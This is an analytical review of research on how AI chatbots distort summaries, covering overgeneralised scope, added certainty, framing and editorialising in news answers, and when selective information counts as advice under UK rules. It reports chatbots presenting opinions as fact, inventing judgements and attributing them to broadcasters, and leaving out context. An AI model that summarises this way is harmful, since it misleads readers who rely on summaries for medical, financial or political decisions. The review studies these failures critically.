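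The three Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 40 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summaries had generalised conclusions, twice as many as among the abstracts (p = 0.064). ChatGPT-4.5 had 41 (p = 0.047), and Peters and Chin-Yee include it among the six models that did differ significantly. Neither p-value meets their corrected threshold of 0.025 for this analysis.

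They also conclude that newer models tended to do worse. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 did do worse than their predecessors, but the decline was not steady across models. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo, one of the older models, produced 50 generalised conclusions from the same abstracts, more than DeepSeek or ChatGPT-4.5.

For 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries by three of the models (GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek) with summaries that experts had written for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts did not generalise significantly more than the articles did. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If half of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, that odds ratio would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did, making them about 1.7 times as likely to contain one,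 not "nearly five times as likely", as people often report. Claude was not one of the three models, so we can't draw conclusions about it from this comparison.

Asking the models for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether this resembles people's tendency to think of a pink elephant when told not to, but they haven't tested the idea. A more ordinary possible explanation is that the instruction didn't mention scope, and "does not" looks no less accurate than "did not". Lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, from 0.7 to 0 reduced the odds by 76%. Many chatbots don't let users change this setting.

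All these figures pool the three features, and in practice the pooled measure follows verb tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and recommendations normally are too, so a text with any generalised conclusion will almost always have one in the present tense. The counts fit this explanation, since the number of specific overgeneralisations equals the number of shifts from past to present wherever Peters and Chin-Yee break their results down by type. A model could therefore score very badly without recommending anything.

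### From finding to recommendation

For the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee do report recommendations separately. The counts below are out of 200 summaries in each row.

| Model and prompt | Recommendation added | Recommendation removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, simple | 5 | 7 |
| LLaMA 2 70B, simple | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 2, simple | 6 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy | 7 | 5 |
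| GPT-4 Turbo, accuracy | 10 | 8 |

With the simple prompt, the models turned a description into a recommendation in 1.5–3% of summaries and a recommendation into a description in 2–5%. All four removed recommendations more often than they added them, so they had no general tendency to give advice when asked only for a summary. They changed the past tense to the present in 5–21.5% of summaries.

The two kinds of change don't cancel out for readers, though, because someone who acts on a "should" that the model added isn't helped by another summary leaving one out. At the average rate of about 2.4%, a person who read one such summary a day would see roughly nine added recommendations in a year.

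Claude 2 added the most recommendations, although it produced the fewest generics and tense shifts. The difference between six and three is too small to rank the models, but it is a reason not to assume that a model that rarely broadens claims will also rarely add recommendations. The accuracy prompt raised the number of added recommendations in the two GPT models from 8 to 17, and additions then outnumbered removals. These numbers are also small, but they give no sign that the prompt reduces added recommendations.

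For the six newer models, Peters and Chin-Yee published only pooled totals. Newer models do sometimes add recommendations, since two of the paper's three examples come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek. But the totals don't show how many of the 48 abstracts that ChatGPT-4o broadened gained a recommendation. The coders recorded the generalised conclusions in public spreadsheets, so someone could sort them by type.

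### "A safe and effective treatment option"

The counts also depend on what the coders accepted as a recommendation. The DeepSeek example concerns a procedure that reroutes blood through the deep veins of the leg, for patients who are at risk of losing a limb and have no conventional way to restore blood flow. The researchers found that it "was safe and could be performed successfully". DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option" for these patients, and Peters and Chin-Yee list that sentence as action-guiding.

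Peters and Chin-Yee discuss a very similar sentence as an example of a generic. In it, LLaMA 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, "is an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. A sentence can be both a generic and advice, so the coding may be consistent, but they don't explain why they use one sentence to illustrate advice and the other to illustrate scope.

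The coders' view of the DeepSeek sentence has some merit. The word "option" is used for someone making a choice, and safety and effectiveness are most of what people want from a treatment. These patients also have no conventional alternative, so telling them that a safe and effective option exists is almost the same as telling them to take it.

Advising a patient to have a procedure because it is "safe and effective" requires a premise about what the patient values. "Should be considered" supplies at least part of that premise. "A safe and effective treatment option" leaves it to the reader, so the phrase seems closer to an evaluation than a recommendation. That phrase may still go beyond the source, because surgeons can perform a procedure successfully without making the patient any better off.

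The rate of 1.5–3% would presumably have been lower if the coders had required a word such as "should" or "recommend", and higher if they had counted every favourable verdict on a treatment. A study of advice in summaries should report explicit recommendations and favourable verdicts separately.

### The source as a yardstick

Peters and Chin-Yee argue that someone who asks only for a summary should get claims as broad as the source's and no broader. They did not try to judge whether the broader claims were justified. They accept that scientists have to generalise, that generics can make complicated findings accessible, and that the public reasonably wants to know what a result means for them now.

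In the newsletter essay *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study measures how closely a summary follows a text, not whether it distorts the evidence. Grawitch argues that abstracts are deliberately cautious, while researchers use an article's discussion section to explain what their results might mean, often in sweeping terms, and that readers expect a summary to include some of this interpretation. Grawitch thinks the study detects departures from an abstract's wording well but cannot distinguish exaggeration from ordinary scientific inference.

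That last point is right, and Peters and Chin-Yee largely concede it. The *Journal Watch* comparison partly answers the other points. Those experts were also writing summaries, had the full article, and did not significantly broaden its claims. Grawitch replies that summaries for clinicians are a separate, restrained genre. But a patient deciding about a treatment needs that restraint at least as much as a doctor, who can fill in the missing limits from experience.

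Abstracts are probably not especially cautious either. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly articles stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. Grawitch criticized discussions especially in the social sciences, so Grawitch and Thelwall may both be right about different fields.

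The choice of journals matters a great deal because the older models' tendency to overgeneralise appeared almost entirely in the medical abstracts. Of the 100 abstracts from medical journals, where past-tense reporting is common, only 20 had generalised conclusions before summarisation. Of the 100 from journals such as *Nature*, 88 already did, which left little to broaden. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 Turbo raised the count from 20 to 50 for the medical abstracts but only from 88 to 91 for the others.

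A summary can therefore get a perfect score by repeating an overreaching claim from its source. Such claims are common in research on AI itself. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, found that about 52% of their abstracts generalized from results on particular models to AI as a class. A chatbot that repeats "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" from such an abstract misleads the reader even though it has inserted nothing.

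### How people read generics

Whether the shift to a generic matters depends on what readers take from it. *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research* (Clelland and Haigh, 2025) points out that a single counterexample refutes a claim about all members of a group, but a generic can hold despite exceptions. People also accept generics on very little evidence. Generics are therefore easy to believe and hard to disprove, which makes them an awkward basis for a decision.

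Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested whether experts and laypeople read generics in the same way. They showed 432 people one-sentence conclusions from psychology and medicine, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." Each person saw some conclusions as generics, some in the past tense and some with a hedge such as "might" or "the study suggests". Participants rated on five-point scales how widely each conclusion applied, how credible it was and how likely they were to use it, for example by sharing it. The researchers also collected 50 sets of ratings each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

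Psychologists rated the generics 0.32 points less widely applicable than laypeople did, and biomedical researchers 0.48 points less. ChatGPT-5 rated them 0.25 points more widely applicable than laypeople did, and DeepSeek 0.53 points more. ChatGPT-5 also rated generics more than a point more credible. Nearly all the laypeople had a bachelor's degree, so the study provides little evidence about readers with less education.

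A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may mean something narrower than a lay reader understands. Even a summary that copies the sentence word for word can give a lay reader a broader claim than the scientist intended.

The evidence on tense is less clear. The study's participants as a whole rated past-tense conclusions 0.36 points lower for how widely they applied, but experts accounted for much of that drop, and laypeople still read past-tense claims as quite general. In *Generic Language in the Communication of Health Research*, readers rated generic and past-tense headlines as equally generalisable, and only the word "some" made a slight difference. This complicates the main figures of Peters and Chin-Yee, which in effect count changes of tense, because those changes may affect a doctor's reading more than a patient's. It also casts doubt on one of their proposed remedies, having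 developers make models report results in the past tense.

Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues also asked people and models how best to report that a treatment had worked in a study. Among the people who made a choice, 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6% chose the bare "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare version 52% of the time, while DeepSeek chose it 4% of the time. In one answer, ChatGPT-5 explained that hedging can "dilute the message" for non-experts. The researchers did not ask the models to summarise anything, so the results are only indirect evidence of why generics turn up in summaries.

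### Models from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the full coding exercise on current models. Grawitch tried the three prompts on Peters and Chin-Yee's own article with ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the shifts did not reliably appear. As Grawitch says, a trial with one article is only an anecdote.

The closest larger study, *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), looks at certainty instead of scope. Changing "may help these patients" to "helps these patients" makes the claim more certain, while changing it to "may help patients" makes it broader. A summary can easily do both. The study gives the example of a radiology report that offered chronic lung disease as one possible explanation for a finding. A model's paraphrase presented it as the explanation, which would nearly settle the matter for someone deciding on treatment.

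Belem and colleagues gave 500 academic abstracts to five models, among them GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, and used an LLM judge to compare the claims in the abstracts with those in the models' outputs. The models made 11–23% of the claims more certain and raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest ratio of increases to decreases, which is a reason for caution about Peters and Chin-Yee's advice to prefer Claude. The researchers call these results initial evidence because they had checked their judge against human ratings of single sentences but not of whole documents.

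Larger models differed in whether they more often raised or lowered certainty. Belem and colleagues asked models to rewrite single scientific findings as newspaper reports. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the certainty of 32% of the findings and lowered that of 24%, while GPT-5.4 raised it for 15% and lowered it for 31%.

Two of the practical lessons from 2025 also look less secure. Belem and colleagues found more distortion at a temperature of 0, most of it towards greater certainty, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee had found fewer generalised conclusions. The studies measured different outcomes in different models, so both results may be correct, but a low temperature is not a general safeguard. Instructions did help this time. When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and preserve the original degree of certainty, the share of distorted newspaper rewrites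 fell from 64% to 42%. Only the instruction about certainty also brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance.

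## Selection, emphasis and framing in accurate summaries

A summary can keep the scope and certainty of every claim it takes from its source and still mislead. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study of chatbots' news answers by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, includes an example. In mid-2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT answered, in part, that climate change had intensified 25 of the 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. According to the source it cited, researchers had recorded 219 weather disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29, of which climate change had intensified 25.

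Correcting the wrong word, "analysed", hardly helps. The sentence "Researchers recorded 219 weather disasters in 2024 and found that climate change had intensified 25 of them" follows from the source, but many readers would conclude from it that climate change worsened about 11% of the disasters. Among the disasters that anyone had investigated, the figure was 86%.

Checking the summary as a whole doesn't catch this either, because a source that entails each sentence also entails all of them together. The wrong impression comes from what the summary leaves out. Readers expect a writer to mention anything important, so they will assume that researchers looked at the other 194 disasters and found no effect.

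Order and tone can mislead in a similar way. Someone could describe the exercise group in the invented knee trial as having "less pain, but more dropouts" or "more dropouts, but less pain". Both phrases are true in the same circumstances, but the first sounds like a warning and the second like an endorsement.

### Frames and remedies

Communication researchers usually call this framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of "a perceived reality" and making them more salient in a text, in a way that promotes a definition of a problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral evaluation or a remedy. Salient information is more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A writer can make a point salient by placing it prominently, repeating it or linking it to a familiar symbol.

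Entman's example is US news coverage of foreign affairs during the cold war. Reports picked out certain events, such as civil wars, as problems. They blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and commended US support for the other side. One sentence can do several of these things, though many do none.

The fourth function, promoting a remedy, is close to advice, and a text can do it by leaving options out. Entman writes that in the debate before the 1991 Gulf War, US news coverage presented two options for dealing with Iraq, war soon or sanctions with war probably later. The coverage left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. A reporter could have quoted supporters of both options accurately and at equal length, and readers would still have had only two choices, both likely to end in war. Likewise, a summary that accurately describes two of the three treatments in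 a medical report recommends against the third by leaving it out.

Entman also warns that counting positive and negative words is not enough to measure framing, because a word in the headline carries more weight than the same word in the ninth paragraph. A change in sentiment between product reviews and their summary, for example, captures only part of a frame. He adds that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influences readers, who bring their own ideas to what they read.

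### The same facts in two wordings

Psychologists often study a narrower kind of framing, in which two descriptions are logically equivalent. The best-known example comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981). Druckman (2001) quotes their definition of a decision frame as the decision-maker's "conception of the acts, outcomes, and contingencies" that go with a choice.

They asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read about lives saved and another about deaths. Entman reports these results:

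| Wording | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | One-third chance that 600 people will be saved, two-thirds chance that none will: 28% |
| Deaths | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | One-third chance that nobody will die, two-thirds chance that 600 people will: 78% |

If 600 people would otherwise die, saving 200 means that 400 die, so the two rows describe the same pair of programmes. The gamble also saves 200 people on average (a third of 600). Yet the change of wording reduced support for the certain option from 72% to 22%.

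An entailment test cannot distinguish between the two wordings, because a source that supports one also supports the other. A summariser of the knee trial has the same choice when reporting dropouts. "87% of participants finished" and "13% of participants dropped out" are equally faithful, so the summariser must pick one or use more words to include both.

Reporting both halves of an outcome may be worthwhile. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Kühberger in which the certain option stated both that 200 people would be saved and that 400 would not. With that wording, the framing effect disappeared. A summary that reports 209 finishers and 31 dropouts takes only a few more words than one that reports either number alone.

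### What a choice of wording gives away

Tversky and Kahneman saw these reversals as failures of rationality, because describing an option differently shouldn't change how good it is. *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* (Sher and McKenzie, 2006) challenged this view. A listener learns both a fact and how the speaker chose to phrase it. If speakers choose one wording more often in some circumstances than in others, the choice is evidence about those circumstances.

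Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing effects and rationality*, set out the argument in terms of probabilities. Call the two equivalent wordings "A" and "B", and let C be some background fact that matters to the listener, for instance that the speaker approves of the thing described. Suppose that speakers are more likely to say "A" when C is true:

P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C)

It follows from Bayes' theorem that C is more probable after the listener hears "A" than after hearing "B":

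P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Speakers' choice of wording does seem to reflect their opinion of what they describe. In one experiment, people read about a research team that was either brilliant or hopeless and then described its record to a manager. Both teams had the same rate of successful projects, but people were much more likely to mention the successes rather than the failures if the team was brilliant. In an earlier study by other researchers, people playing the part of managers gave a larger budget to a team described as having 30 successes in 50 projects than to one described as having 20 failures in 50. If good teams tend to get the positive wording, those managers were responding sensibly to a clue, which Sher and McKenzie call an implicit recommendation.

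Another of their experiments lets us work out how strongly a speaker's wording signals a preference they haven't stated. People read a full description of the disease problem, said which programme they preferred, and then described both programmes to an imaginary committee. Among those who preferred the certain option, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. If a committee member starts out thinking the speaker equally likely to prefer either programme, hearing "200 people will be saved" should raise their estimate of the chance that the speaker prefers the certain option from 50% to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.48), or 63%. Hearing "400 people will die" should instead lower it to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.52), or 27%.

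This does not fully explain the original result. Speakers in that experiment could word each programme separately, whereas Tversky and Kahneman used the same kind of wording for both. McKenzie and colleagues say researchers have not yet established the explanation for choices of that kind. They consider the evidence much better for descriptions of a single quality, such as a survival rate.

Writers can also choose a wording for reasons other than approval. People tend to mention whatever is higher than they expected. In an experiment by Sher and McKenzie, people rolled a die with black and white faces six times. Among those who rolled three blacks and three whites, 83% described the result by the number of blacks if only one face was black, compared with 36% if five faces were black. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021) examines two similar habits, describing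 a set by its larger part or by the part that has grown. So a writer may choose "87% finished" because they think well of the trial, or only because 87% is the larger part.

People don't necessarily accept the view they detect in a sentence's framing. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) found this when they studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which affirms equality but makes boys the standard.

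### When the speaker is a language model

The speakers in these experiments were people, but the argument would also apply to a chatbot. The speaker doesn't need to have opinions, as long as the wording varies with something the listener wants to know. Models learn from human writing, so they may well have picked up the habit of describing good teams by their successes.

It can be hard to tell what a chatbot's wording is evidence of. Suppose a patient asks for a summary of a paper about an operation and reads that "15% of patients died within five years". If the paper used those words, the summary rightly passes on a clue about the authors' view. But the paper may have reported 85% survival, and the model may have switched to deaths because its training data made 15% look high for this operation. The wording would then carry real information, but the patient would mistake the model's assessment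 for the authors'. The model might also have been responding to the patient's own question. A patient who asks whether an operation is dangerous and gets a figure for deaths may think the wording confirms their worry, when it only reflects how they asked.

Finally, the wording may be a matter of chance, because models choose words partly at random. McKenzie and colleagues point out that participants can learn nothing from wording that experimenters assign at random. Readers could likewise learn nothing from the wording of a model that was equally likely to write about deaths or survivors, regardless of the source. But they could not know this and might draw a conclusion anyway.

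In six experiments with 1,211 people, Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, found that framing consistently had less effect when speaker and listener were competing. When the speaker had little choice of wording, the effect shrank only sometimes. Leong (2018) also found that listeners stopped drawing different conclusions from different wordings when their interests conflicted with the speaker's. If these results apply to chatbots, people who see a chatbot as a helpful assistant will interpret its wording much as they would a colleague's, even if they know a machine produced it.

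Sher and McKenzie's experiment with the two research teams would be easy to repeat with a model as the speaker. A researcher would give the model pairs of reports with identical success rates, one about a brilliant team and one about a hopeless team, and count how often it mentioned successes. Changing the wording of the report and of the request would show how much each affects that count.

### Counting frames in news summaries

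Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, measured how often news summaries have a frame. They gathered 15,499 summaries by 27 systems, including older models such as BART and GPT-2 and newer ones such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA. The articles came from the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues used, in which each article's introductory sentence serves as the human summary.

Pastorino and Moosavi call a summary framed when it presents the article through an identifiable interpretation, for instance by selective emphasis, evaluative words or an assignment of blame. In one of their examples, the BBC's sentence says a study found that donkey, water buffalo and goat meat had been sold in South Africa as burgers and sausages. A system wrote that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal" over meat products "that contain animals". It left out the species, which were the news,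 and added a scandal. Pastorino and Moosavi note that both sentences can be compatible with the facts.

Three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-nano) acted as a jury and labelled every summary "framed" or "not framed" by majority vote. An expert in framing labelled a random sample of 320 summaries, consulting a second expert in doubtful cases. Agreement between the jury and the experts was fair to good (kappa = 0.616). The experts confirmed 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels in the sample, but found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had labelled "not framed".

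Pastorino and Moosavi use these two percentages to correct the jury's counts. Each summary gets a score of 0.778 if the jury called it framed and 0.163 if it did not, and a system's framing rate is the average score. If p is the share of summaries that the jury called framed, then

framing rate = 0.778p + 0.163(1 − p)

If the jury labels half of a system's summaries as framed, the estimated rate is 0.5 × 0.778 + 0.5 × 0.163, or 47%. The estimate ranges from 16.3%, when the jury labels none of the summaries as framed, to 77.8%, when it labels all of them as framed. The correction also shrinks differences between systems, so a gap of ten percentage points in the jury's labels becomes about six.

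This works well for an average over similar texts, but it assumes that the jury makes the same mistakes on every system and topic. The main result is a comparison with sentences written by journalists, but the 320 checked summaries all came from models, so the sample cannot show how well the jury judges journalists' sentences.

The larger models, such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA, often framed more than the BBC's journalists did, while small models often framed less. The small models' lower framing isn't much of an advantage, because many of their summaries were too poor to convey an interpretation. Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the larger models within a family tended to frame slightly less (a correlation of −0.44).

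Training seems to matter more. Models with additional training on the BBC's summaries had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than their base versions. Pastorino and Moosavi also found that framed texts tended to be longer, though the correlation was only 0.19. The BBC's summaries are single sentences, so training on them presumably makes a model's summaries shorter, which could account for a little of the reduction.

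The journalists framed 31% of summaries about health and science, the lowest rate for any topic, and about 53% of those about politics, the highest. Nearly all the most capable models framed political summaries more often than the journalists did, and many also did so on health and science. The health and science result matters more for advice, because someone reading about a treatment probably doesn't expect a slant, whereas readers of political news may.

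The benchmark detects whether a summary is framed, but not whether the summariser added the framing. If an article treats the sale of donkey meat as a growing scandal, a faithful summary should do so too, and the benchmark would count it as framed. Comparing people and models on the same articles helps, but it can't show whether a particular frame came from the article. That would require labelling the articles as well and counting the summaries whose frame differs from their source's.

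The 27 systems are also old, and they summarised one English news article at a time, in very few words. Today's chatbots often write longer summaries of several documents, which gives them more room for context but also more choices about what to put first. We can therefore learn little from the older systems about how often current models frame what they summarise.

### Chatbots' answers about the news

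Two studies by broadcasters come closer to everyday use and compare what a chatbot wrote with what its sources contained. Many people now see AI news summaries. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) reports that an average of 20% of respondents in nine countries had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the previous week.

In December 2024 the BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking them to use BBC sources where possible. BBC journalists with expertise in each subject graded the answers. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) reports that they found significant editorialising in more than 10% of the answers from Copilot and Gemini, 7% from Perplexity and 3% from ChatGPT.

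Sometimes the opinion had no visible source. Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025) reports that Perplexity called Iran's actions in the Middle East conflict "restrained" and Israel's "aggressive", although the BBC article did neither. In other cases the opinion came from someone in the story. ChatGPT and Copilot both described proposed limits on assisted dying as "strict". Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* attributes that description to Kim Leadbeater, the member of parliament who had proposed the law. The answers stated it as fact and omitted the opponents who disputed it, although the BBC had quoted them too.

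The larger study by the EBU and the BBC used free versions of the same four assistants in May and June 2025. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked them 30 common questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", and journalists graded 2,709 answers. They checked separately for opinions presented as fact, editorialising and missing context. Editorialising meant adding words that implied a point of view or value judgement absent from the cited source. The journalists counted it only in the 2,221 answers that used or referred to their own organisation's material.

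The table gives the percentage of answers with a significant problem of each kind, worked out from the study's published counts.

| Assistant | Opinion presented as fact | Editorialising | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| Copilot | 6 | 3 | 23 |
| Gemini | 6 | 11 | 13 |
| Perplexity | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| All four | 6 | 6 | 14 |

With minor problems included, 24% of the answers presented opinion as fact and 20% editorialised.

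Copilot had the lowest rate of editorialising and by far the highest rate of missing context. The Swedish broadcaster SVT thought this was probably because Copilot gave the shortest answers. A measure that counted only inserted words would have ranked it the safest of the four. Yet in one answer about China's exports, Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate between two opposing views and reported only one of them.

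Several of the added judgements perform the functions that Entman listed. Perplexity explained US tariffs as the result of a "politically motivated formula", a description that appeared in neither of the sources it cited. ChatGPT called the method behind the tariffs "simplistic, even flawed" and attributed that judgement to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF, which had used neither word. Gemini recommended a remedy, telling the German broadcaster ARD that a "drastic and rapid reduction" of emissions to zero was necessary, and credited ARD's news service without linking to a particular report. Many climate scientists would agree, but a news service that reports their view has not itself made that recommendation.

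The journalists were stricter about quotations than Ding and colleagues, whose rules let a summary state a named person's claim as fact. Copilot described NATO membership as providing "the best security guarantees in modern history", drawing on an interview with the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra. Czech Radio's reviewer called the answer highly misleading because it presented Vondra's opinion as fact. The journalists' rule is better for a reader who wants to know whom to believe.

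The assistants appear to have improved between the two studies. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%, and editorialising also became less common. The first round covered 362 answers and the second 237. The questions and the versions of some assistants also changed, so part of the fall may have other causes. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested.

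Neither study measured summarising in the strict sense, since the assistants were answering questions and found most of their own sources. The judges were not entirely disinterested, because the broadcasters were protecting their reputation for impartiality. The share of answers judged to have significant editorialising ranged from 2% to 15%, depending on the organisation. Some of that range may come from differences between languages, and some from differences in how strict the journalists were. Project teams rechecked every problem that a journalist had marked as significant, which would have removed false alarms but not found problems that the journalist had missed.

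### A fair standard of comparison

In a review of the psychology of framing, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue that framing is a natural and unavoidable feature of communication. Someone who summarises a 40-page report in five sentences has to leave out nearly all of it, and logic alone can't determine which five points are neutral. On this view, we should judge a model by whether it frames more than a competent person would. If journalists frame about 53% of political summaries, we can hardly fault a model for framing 50%.

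This is a useful correction to studies that report a rate only for machines, as the two broadcasters' studies do. We can't tell whether 6% is high without knowing how often journalists editorialise when they answer the same questions. The answer also depends on which people we compare the machines with. The BBC's introductory sentences have to draw readers into an article, so they may be livelier than a summary written for someone making a decision. Experts writing for clinicians in *NEJM Journal Watch* would probably set a more demanding standard for summaries of medical research.

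A human baseline for the framing rate also doesn't measure the direction of the framing. Suppose two summarisers of investment reports each frame half of their summaries, but one favours buying as often as selling and the other always favours buying. Their framing rates are the same, but only the second would push its readers steadily towards one decision. Direction matters especially for a popular chatbot because a single model may summarise documents for millions of people who have no reason to suspect a pattern, whereas newspaper readers may know their paper's leanings and can compare it with a rival.

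For most decisions, the source is a better standard for a summary than neutrality or human habit. A summary should be as one-sided or as balanced as the report it summarizes, with opinions attributed to whoever holds them. We then don't need to define a neutral text, at least for added words such as "aggressive" or "flawed", because we only have to check whether the source used them or something equivalent.

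Omissions are harder to judge because every summary has thousands of them. They can also matter legally, because selecting facts can help turn information into advice. One practical test is to restore a missing fact and ask whether a reader would reach a different conclusion. Knowing the names of the knee trial's authors would not change most patients' conclusions, but knowing about the 31 dropouts might. Mentioning the 190 weather disasters that nobody investigated would also change a reader's conclusion.

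## When giving information counts as giving advice

A summary that leaves out an awkward fact can push a reader towards a decision without telling them to do anything. People often advise one another indirectly too. In the lecture *Logic and Conversation*, Paul Grice imagined a teacher writing a reference for a former student who has applied for a job in philosophy. The letter praises the student's English and regular attendance at tutorials, and says nothing else. The reader assumes the teacher is trying to help and would have mentioned any talent for philosophy, and so concludes that the student has none.

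Grice called this kind of message an implicature. The speaker conveys it without stating it, and the listener works it out by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. Unlike an entailment, an implicature can be cancelled. The teacher could add that the student is also a fine philosopher without contradicting the letter. An entailment check would therefore find nothing wrong with the letter, although any hiring committee would understand it as advice not to hire.

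### Four features of advice

In *Speech Acts* (1969), John Searle described advising as closer to telling people what is best for them than to asking them to do it. Edward Hinchman argued in *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005) that an adviser invites the listener's trust, and that reasonable trust can give the listener a reason to act. Together with Grice's work, these accounts suggest that advice usually has four features: the speaker says what to do, the speaker intends this to guide the listener, the listener can reasonably take it as guidance (uptake), and it concerns the listener's own situation.

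These features normally occur together, so we need unusual cases to separate them. Suppose a patient who has forgotten their glasses asks a doctor to read a leaflet aloud. The leaflet says that people with knee pain should exercise twice a week. That sentence is a recommendation, but the doctor is only reading it for the patient. The sociologist Erving Goffman distinguished the person who utters some words from the person who composed them and the person whose position they express. Here the doctor fills only the first role. If the patient instead asked "What should I do about my knee?" and the doctor answered by reading out the same sentence, the doctor would be vouching for it and applying it to this patient. The content is the same in both cases, so content alone doesn't make something advice.

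A person can give advice without saying what someone should do. Suppose a visitor asks a friend where to eat, and the friend, who knows five restaurants nearby, names one. The friend hasn't told the visitor to go there and may have named the first place that came to mind. The visitor can still reasonably take it as a recommendation, since the friend presumably had a reason for naming that one. If the meal is terrible, the friend could truthfully say "I never said you should go", but that would be a poor excuse.

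The third case is a summary for someone who has said what they are deciding. A user tells a chatbot, "I retire in two years and I'm thinking of moving my savings into this fund. Can you summarise its annual report?" Cooperative speakers say what is relevant, so the user will take the facts in the summary as the ones that matter for this choice, and may take the absence of a warning as reassurance. The request has already tied the summary to the user's decision. Calling every such summary advice would go too far, because nobody could then answer a factual question from someone making a decision without advising them. But a lopsided selection of facts is much closer to advice here than in a summary for a student writing an essay.

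### A speaker without clear intentions

A language model can easily meet three of these criteria. It can tell users what to do, they can reasonably take what it writes as guidance, and it can adapt that guidance to what they have said. The intention criterion is harder to meet because, for Grice, a speaker who implicates something expects the listener to be able to work it out, and it is disputed whether a model expects anything.

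We could look for the intention in the people around the model instead. The company that trained it wants it to be helpful, but has no opinion about this fund. The user wanted a summary. Quite possibly, nobody intended the words "only marginally ahead of its index" to put anyone off. If so, nobody gave advice under a definition that requires intention.

The law often avoids this difficulty by judging a communication from the outside. The UK restricts financial promotions, which are invitations or inducements to invest, and a minister told Parliament that "inducement" implies some design or purpose. But the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, asks whether a reasonable observer would think that the communicator intended to persuade. This test appears in *PERG 8 Financial promotion and related activities*, part of the FCA's manual on which activities it regulates.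 It applies to promotions, not advice, but someone could apply it to a machine's output without deciding whether the machine has a mind. The minister also said that the restriction would not apply when a recipient simply misunderstands a communication, so a reader's reaction isn't enough by itself.

Whether information counts as advice then depends mostly on uptake, and in particular on the word "reasonably". Research on information leakage showed that readers can draw conclusions from wording that nobody meant as a signal. Whether they can reasonably treat those conclusions as guidance depends partly on what people expect from chatbots, so the same sentence could become advice as those expectations change.

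### The UK test for investments

UK law regulates advice on the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment. Much ordinary advice falls outside this definition. For example, telling someone to open a stocks and shares ISA, a type of tax-free account, counts as guidance if the speaker doesn't name an investment to put in it.

The FCA's *PERG 8.28 Advice or information*, which doesn't bind the courts, describes information as statements of fact or figures, and advice as requiring an element of opinion. Facts do not become advice merely because a customer takes them into account. They can become advice when the speaker adds a comment or value judgement about their relevance to the customer's decision, or when the selection of facts involves a value judgement and tends to influence that decision. One of the FCA's examples is information provided "on a selected, rather than balanced,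 basis".

Information that includes any significant element of evaluation, value judgement or persuasion is likely to be advice. "This investment is a very good buy but it is your decision" is advice, even though it leaves the decision to the customer. In doubtful cases, the FCA asks whether an impartial observer would conclude that the customer could reasonably have understood the words as advice. The observer has to consider the context and the exchange between the parties, including the customer's question. If an investor asks for a recommendation, any response is likely to count as advice. An accurate restatement of a fund report could therefore be information if the customer asked "Summarise this" but advice if the customer asked "Should I buy this?"

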